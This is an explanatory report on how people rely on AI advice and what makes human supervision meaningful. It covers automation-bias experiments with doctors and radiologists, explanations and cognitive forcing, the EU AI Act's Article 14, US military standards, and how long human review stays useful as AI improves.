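Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone or something else, while reliance is what people do with the advice, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) explains. People's reliance doesn't always match their trust. In the hiring experiment, biased recommendations swayed even some participants who rated them as poor. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what people said about relying on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A staff survey about trust is therefore a weak guide to how staff use the software.

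A doctor who would have made the same diagnosis alone agrees with the AI without relying on it. To measure reliance, researchers therefore need the person's answer from before the advice, as in the clinical studies of overrides. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates: how often people adopt the AI's right answer when their own was wrong, and how often they keep their own right answer when the AI's is wrong. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, an older method counts a right final answer as appropriate reliance even if the person and the AI agreed from the start. Studies that report the same level of appropriate reliance can therefore have measured different things.

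Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used Schemmer's rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a language model that cited medical sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors adopted the model's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64%), and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (65%).

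The model was right in most of these disagreements, so the doctors rejected correct advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice only 17 times, even though the two rates look well balanced. Based on the published counts, the model alone would have scored about 87%, more than the doctors scored with its help.

### The two errors

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong output when one would have judged correctly alone. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

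| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right (%) | Correct when the advice was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the 12 wrong. The size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table, because the table compares different mammograms. If the 12 were unusually hard, readers would have got some of them wrong without any advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the ten correct suggestions at the start established its credibility.

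*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made a cleaner comparison, since its nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI falsely marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. This suggests that the steep drop in the mammography experiment is not inevitable, though with just 30 readings per group, it doesn't prove that experts are immune to false marks.

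Experts may be more prone to the opposite error. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 95 people advice from GPT-4 as they judged whether tutors had praised pupils well. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people who had never tutored followed it more consistently and gained more from it.

Anything that makes people more willing to accept advice will lead them to reject right advice less often and follow wrong advice more often. Suppose that in each of 100 cases either the person or the AI is right, but not both, and that the AI is right in 70. Someone who follows right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time gets 60 cases right, 42 by following the AI and 18 by rejecting its advice. If they become 20 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, they get 68 right, 56 by following the AI and 12 by rejecting its advice. Their accuracy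 rises, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI had been right in only 50 of the cases, they would have got 60 right both before and after the change.

So a remedy can look successful merely because the AI in the experiment was better than the people. It should be judged by whether it helps people accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

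### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people spot an AI's faulty reasoning and reject advice based on it. Many experiments had found that people did better with explained advice, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was generally far more accurate than the people. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

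Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer. Each group had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they reached 89%, so the team achieved complementarity. Adding an explanation didn't improve on this (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and hurt it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

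Explanations written by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy either, so poor explanations were not the whole problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less, but those who doubted its advice still had to find the right answer themselves, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

More recent papers report similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% with one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

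*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help unless they let people check the answer. If an AI tells a tenant that the lease allows them to leave early, a list of the words that most influenced its answer is almost useless. A pointer to clause 14 is much better because the tenant can read the clause, though this takes time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced over-reliance mainly when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a good reason to check.

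### Stated confidence

People can use an AI's confidence figures to decide which advice to check. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI made one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven on the 25 where it was least confident. But it was right on 72% of those least confident reviews, so overriding it on all of them would help only people who were right more often than that.

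The experiment can't show how much the confidence figure contributed, because everyone who got advice also saw the figure. In the 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI experiments, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

A confidence display takes the user almost no effort to read, which is a good reason to include one if it is accurate. The raw figures in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them using further reviews whose right answers they knew. Like deferral rules, a confidence display gives no warning when the AI is confidently wrong, and it may even lead people to stop checking.

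### Making people think first

Someone who sees the advice immediately may never form an opinion of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to prevent this, all examples of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third had to click a button to get it.

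The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient.

| | All meals (%) | Meals the AI got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56 | 8 |
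| Cognitive forcing | 57 | 27 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Even with forcing, people did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. As the AI was wrong about a quarter of them, the figures imply that people's accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently made them reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes this as a known drawback of the method. Forcing may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation would do much more harm than rejecting a right one, for example when the AI proposes irreversible surgery.

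The method also takes time, and people find it more complicated. The people who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction could easily pick the one that encourages the most blind acceptance.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But the gap was small in choosing which ingredient to replace, where they gained 21 points and the others gained 17.

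### Feedback on outcomes

People who find out whether each decision was right can learn where the AI tends to fail and where they themselves do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, which had found that teams did worse on average than their best member. Participants received such feedback in only ten of the papers. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback.

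Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. The table gives the team's advantage over its best member as Hedges' g, with 95% intervals. Negative figures mean the team did worse.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

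The clearest result is that teams given explanations without feedback did worse than their best member. Teams given both probably did better than their best member, but the interval includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations become useful once people can learn when to believe them by seeing the outcomes.

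This is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. No experiment in the 74 papers gave feedback to only some of its participants. The experiments with feedback also differed from the rest in their tasks, participants and AI, and any of these differences could explain the better results.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which participants learned the right answer after every question, supplied 36 of the 98 results with feedback, but its teams might have beaten the AI without any. The researchers also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. On the reviews, they paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying an AI that scored 84%. Although everyone received feedback, explanations added no benefit beyond the confidence figure.

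Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with other features of the experiments, adding them one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the difference, but several acting together, or something that nobody recorded, still could. An experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not would settle the question and be fairly cheap to run.

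Feedback is hard to give outside the laboratory because it requires knowing the right answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave participants no feedback because professionals often get it late or never. A hospital could let its doctors practise with the AI on old cases with known outcomes, and repeat the exercise whenever the AI changes.

Experience can also teach people to rely on AI too much. If the AI is nearly always right, feedback mostly rewards them for accepting its advice. Spatola found that people relied more over time on systems that simply gave them the answer, and then missed even obvious errors when those systems started to go wrong. Practice cases should therefore include plenty of the AI's mistakes.

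### Doctors and language models

Most of these experiments used AI that chose between a few fixed answers. With a chatbot, people can ask their own questions and argue with the reply, which might make the advice easier to test. A reply may also contain a dozen recommendations, some right and some wrong, all equally fluent.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not clearly help doctors. In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the tests they proposed. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had carefully worked out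 their instructions to the model, whereas the doctors had no training in how to use it.

A year later, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases but changed how doctors and AI worked together. A version of GPT-4 wrote its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others had to write their own first.

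Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it. The doctors in this trial had more experience with AI than those in the earlier one, so the new design may not be the only reason for the better results. Those who went first also got a second look at each case, which might have improved their answers a little even without the AI.

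Deciding before seeing the AI's analysis gave doctors no advantage here, though research on cognitive forcing might suggest it would. Doctors who saw the analysis first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the AI was much more accurate than the doctors, so they had less to gain from resisting its advice.

Another is that the doctors had influenced the AI. Those who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these chats, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first, even though its instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who mistakes this repetition for a second opinion counts the same evidence twice, as the chest X-ray readers did. A simple solution is to withhold the doctor's answers from the AI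 until it has finished its own analysis.

People still reject correct advice from newer models. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 doctors to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but worse than many AI systems did alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with GPT-5.4, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their plans.

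Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's alone. This is because most serious errors in such plans are omissions, and the doctors and the AI omitted different things. But the scoring may favor long plans, since it could count a step as missing when the doctor had taken it for granted. A doctor may also leave out a recommendation because twelve instructions are too many for a patient to follow.

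In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors were more likely to follow a model's advice when a cited source seemed to support it, even if the advice was wrong, although being able to read the source should help doctors judge the advice. They adopted right advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they thought none did. When the model was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

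The numbers are small, and the study had no group that saw the answers without citations. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a citation evidently doesn't protect a doctor who misreads it, and checking whether a passage supports a diagnosis can be as hard as making the diagnosis.

Training does not reliably prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal advice on six cases. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six, and these doctors scored 14 points lower. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained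 doctors would have done worse.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is on tests, along with a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. The rating was the average from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

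The traffic light is a form of stated confidence, with the advantage that it does not depend on the adviser's own confidence rating. The trial did not separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. The errors may also have been easy for the other models to detect because the researchers planted them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake without such intervention, other models trained on much the same text may make it too, and the light would then be green.

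## What makes human supervision meaningful

The doctors in these trials had time to think about any advice and could reject it. Many people who officially supervise an AI have far less control, but they also satisfy a rule that a person must review every decision.

### Five conditions for control

Supervision that is more than a formality is often called meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* describes broad agreement that having a person simply approve the AI's suggestions is not enough, especially when lives are at stake. There is less agreement on what would be enough. A United Nations expert group quoted by Diggelen (2024) accepted that the "human element" is important but wanted more clarity about the type and degree of human involvement.

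Boardman and Butcher gave a fairly precise answer in 2019, which the National Academies committee quotes. They define meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI system and lead to the best possible outcome. The person must have:

1. freedom of choice;
2. the ability to affect the system's behaviour;
3. time to engage with the system and change what it does;
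4. enough understanding of the situation;
5. the ability to predict what the system will do and what effect its surroundings will have.

Nobody can predict every output of a machine-learning system, and a person who could would have little need for the system. The fifth condition makes more sense if it means knowing which kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that flags claims as fraudulent, and a reviewer must confirm each verdict before the office stops payments. The reviewer can reverse any verdict, but has 20 seconds per case and can't see the bank records and forms the software used.

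| Condition | Does the reviewer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Yes |
| Ability to affect the system | Partly: the reviewer can reverse a verdict but not change how the software judges the next claim |
| Time | Enough to press a button, but not to examine a claim |
| Understanding of the situation | No, because the reviewer sees no evidence |
| Ability to predict the system | No, because the reviewer can't find out which verdicts were wrong |

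The authority to overturn an AI's fraud verdicts is of no use to a reviewer without evidence of which ones are wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. If the reviewer confirms them all, 10 honest people lose their benefits. If the reviewer reverses 10 at random, on average one reversal will help an honest person and nine will let a fraudulent claim through, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 18.

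Reviewers need both access to the records and enough time to read them, because neither helps much without the other. Providing both is expensive. At 20 seconds per case, one person gets through 1,440 cases in an eight-hour day, while at 10 minutes per case the same work takes 30 people. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, points out in *Green* (Hindi, 2025) that real reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

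### Being present, being liable and being in control

Military writers often describe a person's role by their place in a "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that a human in the loop is directly involved in a process, a human on the loop oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human off the loop is absent. These terms don't describe what the person can do. The benefits reviewer, for example, is in the loop but has almost no control.

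A person can also have control without being present. An engineer at a waterworks might test an automatic valve, set the pressure at which it closes and connect it to only one pipe. The engineer then largely determines what the valve will do, even while asleep. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, disputes the view that meaningful control of a military system requires a person to be present in the decision. According to GovCon Exec, a NATO task group similarly concluded that control depends on the whole system of people and machines and needs attention throughout the system's life.

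Control set up in advance works only in conditions that somebody foresaw, which is a much bigger problem for brittle AI than for a valve.

A person can be liable for a result they were unable to influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives the example of a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. The rule has not changed for decades, although autopilots now do much of the flying.

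### The argument that a supervisor makes AI safe

Organisations often justify using an imperfect AI on the grounds that a person supervises it. This argument has four premises:

1. The supervisor will notice the AI's errors.
2. The supervisor will understand them well enough to know what to do.
3. The supervisor will correct them in time.
4. The supervisor will correct errors more often than they spoil good outputs.

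Losses at the first three steps compound. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The supervisor notices 70% of them, understands 80% of those, and acts in time on 90% of the errors they understand. The supervisor therefore corrects only about 25 errors, or half. If they also spoil 1% of the 950 good outputs, the total falls from 50 errors to about 34. If they spoil 3%, it rises to about 53.

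Even if all four premises are true, 34 errors may still be too many for the AI to be safe to use. The number also doesn't show how serious each error is. A hospital may accept several needless delays if its supervisor prevents one fatal overdose.

The evidence on attention and skill casts doubt on the first three premises, especially for systems that rarely fail. The fourth premise was false in four of the seven clinical studies of overrides and true in the other three. The argument therefore holds for only some teams, so an organisation that relies on it needs evidence about its own supervisors.

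Supervisors can notice trouble and still fail, as in two accidents described by Elish. In one, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had plenty of alarms, but no instrument showed the reactor's water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had rightly started, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

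On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Lowering the nose corrects a stall. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

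Neither system used modern AI, and a study of accidents leaves out the times when operators prevented one. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. Still, the two cases show that a supervisor's failure can start with the design of the display.

### Who gets the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human operator.

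Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored problems with clogged filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. After the Air France crash, American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

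The rules for certifying autopilots make this more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones too, and discussed the crash in Tempe. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Uber was never charged with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she had been watching a television show and deserved part of the blame. But Uber's poor management of risk had also contributed to the crash.

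The nearest human doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish explains that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned unless patients complained of pain. Elish was studying how the public assigns blame, not legal liability.

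Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. People could instead be held responsible for what they control. An operator would answer for watching television, a designer for a misleading display, and the manager of the benefits office for the 20-second limit. This would also satisfy those who argue that somebody has to be accountable and a machine can't be.

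### Rules that make flawed systems acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People seem unable to do what the policies expect of them, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can adopt a bad tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the tool does harm.

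In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they would still use their own discretion. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, but it did not require evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

Green would make what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, in place of human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office would probably fail at the first stage, since its reviewers can't detect a wrong verdict.

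One reply to Green is that some reviewers do correct algorithms. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, whose case Green also discusses, resisted many wrong scores. But they could hear the caller's account and look up the records themselves. Their success shows that people can be useful supervisors under good conditions, and supports Green's demand that agencies prove those conditions exist.

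Another reply is that governments should improve human review before giving up on it. Spatola warns that review can become "procedural theater", but wants to redesign the reviewer's job. Agencies would check whether staff can realistically review carefully under time pressure, and test whether they can still detect failures after using the system for a long time. They would also monitor whether staff increasingly over-rely on the system, and make sure reviewers can override it in practice. Spatola and Green differ in emphasis, but both want evidence of what reviewers achieve.

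### The moral case for a human decision

Some people think humans should make certain decisions even where a machine would be more accurate. They argue that a parent who may lose custody of a child is owed a hearing by someone who can listen, give reasons and show mercy. Many also believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it chooses its targets.

Insisting on a human hearing can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a judge would get 100 of every 1,000 custody cases wrong and software would get 80 wrong. If the judge decides, 20 more families get a wrong decision. Someone who thinks every parent has a right to a human hearing may accept this, but someone who cares only about outcomes for the families will not. More accurate measurements would show how many more families are affected, but would not settle the disagreement.

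In some cases, a compromise is to let the software make the first decision and let anyone unhappy with it appeal to a judge before it takes effect, though this could not work for weapons because the target has no chance to appeal.

The moral case also depends on a person actually making the decision. The benefits reviewer never hears from the claimant and can't give reasons, so the 20-second check neither improves the decision nor gives the claimant a hearing.

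### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes several of the conditions for control legal duties. Article 14 covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, the people who do this must be able to:

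- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and asylum. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

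These duties cover four of Boardman and Butcher's conditions fairly well. They don't cover time, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 20 seconds. The benefits office would struggle to comply anyway, because its reviewer can't interpret a verdict that comes without evidence.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may appear, because it requires only that reviewers can be aware of the bias, not that they resist it. The doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the advice contained errors. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

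Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The official text published by the European Union sets two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
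| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities weren't ready in time. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

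Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a company sells a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the benefits office installed its software today and never changed its design significantly, it could keep its 20-second reviews for more than three years without breaching Article 14.

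The amendments left the text of Article 14 unchanged, but they let the European Commission limit the duty for some products where other EU safety law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. The amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff who work with AI. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

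### The US military's standard

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has its own standard for autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department introduced this wording in a 2012 directive and kept it in the 2023 revision.

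The standard refers to human judgement and does not require anyone to control the weapon in real time. The National Academies committee quotes Congress's research service, which explains that people must be involved more broadly, in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Operators also need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand.

A ship may have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The captain knows how the guns behave, checks that no friendly aircraft are near, and switches the guns on for an hour. They then fire without further approval, because a missile may arrive within seconds. This arrangement could well satisfy the American standard. It meets Boardman and Butcher's conditions when the captain switches the guns on, but perhaps not afterwards, when the captain may have no time to stop a mistaken shot.

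The flexibility is useful, since a captain who had to approve every shot might lose the ship. But it's unclear how much human judgement counts as "appropriate". The same wording could cover a weapon that searches a city for days, where the captain's knowledge of the surroundings would soon be out of date.

### The statement of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, asked the US Congress for much more specific rules. It wants Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, such as defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport, unless the AI has certain safeguards and has passed certain tests.

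The first safeguard is transparency. The AI would have to show people its goals, its current state and its assigned tasks. It would also have to show how well it is performing, what it is about to do and whether it can handle upcoming situations. Two further safeguards are accountability to human decision-makers, within safety constraints, and protection against cyberattacks and manipulation.

The tests would cover the people as well as the AI. Developers would have to show that the AI performs accurately where people will use it and that it can detect and correct its own unexpected behaviour. They would also have to show that it helps its supervisors understand its decisions and detect and respond to its errors. This last test would provide evidence for the first two premises of the safety argument. For example, an examiner could plant errors in an AI's output and count how many the supervisors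 catch.

Tests in realistic conditions can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The National Academies committee describes software for detecting a diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The committee also wanted better ways to test people and AI together at and beyond the AI's limits.

HFES did not specify how many errors a supervisor must catch, or whether an AI could pass if it was safer without a supervisor. Some of its evidence about AI's abilities was also out of date. But its demand for joint tests doesn't depend on that evidence, because supervisors may be unable to detect the remaining errors of even a very capable AI.

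The statement was partly a response to a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to HFES, the government pressed Anthropic to let the department use its AI without constraints. Anthropic replied that the technology was not suitable for autonomous operations or mass surveillance. The government then cancelled its contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which HFES called punitive and reckless.

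The department argued that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. The case for this is reasonable, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters. But a lawful use can still rely on an AI that fails too often, or on supervisors who can't tell when it has failed. A clause in a supplier's contract doesn't settle whether either problem exists, whereas the joint tests that HFES proposed could provide evidence.

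## How long AI will need human supervision

An AI that fails too often for some use today may be reliable enough next year, so the need for a supervisor can change with each new model. How it changes depends on what the supervisor is there to do. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions written by an AI may catch a wrong dose. They may also know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient hopes to become pregnant or would accept more pain to stay alert. And they sign the prescription, so somebody is answerable if it does harm. Better AI could make the dose check unnecessary without removing the need for someone to sign.

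### When a person no longer improves accuracy

As an AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 29. If a new version gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 8 and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to 22.

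Human review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 2.4%. A reviewer who spoiled only one good output in 1,000 would stay useful until the AI's error rate fell to about 0.12%. The model by Amin and colleagues likewise implies that AI alone will eventually outperform people assisted by AI, unless people get better at using it.

In chess, people were still useful years after a computer beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers, and teams that combined the two beat strong machines playing alone. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, defeating grandmasters who had computers of their own. According to Kasparov, the amateurs were exceptionally good at getting their programs to examine the right positions in depth.

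The two amateurs were much weaker players than their programs, yet they improved the result. In the clinical studies of overrides, however, the team did better than the clinicians or the AI alone only when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. One likely reason for the difference is that the amateurs could compare several programs and look harder where their answers differed, so they didn't have to play better than a program themselves.

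It is less clear when human help stopped being useful. Teams still won more games than unaided programs in a freestyle chess tournament in 2014, but a program playing alone won a similar event in 2017. These tournaments were few and the entrants used different hardware, so the exact date is uncertain. People therefore seem to have remained useful for at least ten years after machines overtook the world champion, and perhaps for nearly twenty. Today's best programs make so few mistakes that a person has almost nothing to correct.

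Other fields differ from chess in ways that affect how long a person can help.

| | Chess | Medicine | Driving | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine have all the relevant facts? | Yes | Often not | Not always | No |
| Is the goal fixed? | Yes | It varies with the patient | Mostly | People disagree about it |
| When is the result known? | At the end of the game | After days or years | At once for a crash | After years, if ever |
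| Can one test cheaply and often? | Yes | Only on past cases | Partly, by simulation | Hardly |

In all four, the value of human supervision depends on how many outputs people correct and how many they spoil. Reading a scan is fairly similar to chess because the image contains most of the relevant information, whereas choosing a treatment also depends on what the patient wants. In driving, a person has little time to intervene, and on city streets Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

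Chess players could tell when humans had stopped improving the AI's play because every game has a result. A ministry that uses AI to draft housing policy has no comparable measure, so it could keep its human reviewers for years after they had begun to make the drafts worse, or dismiss them while they were still catching serious errors.

### Goals, information and responsibility

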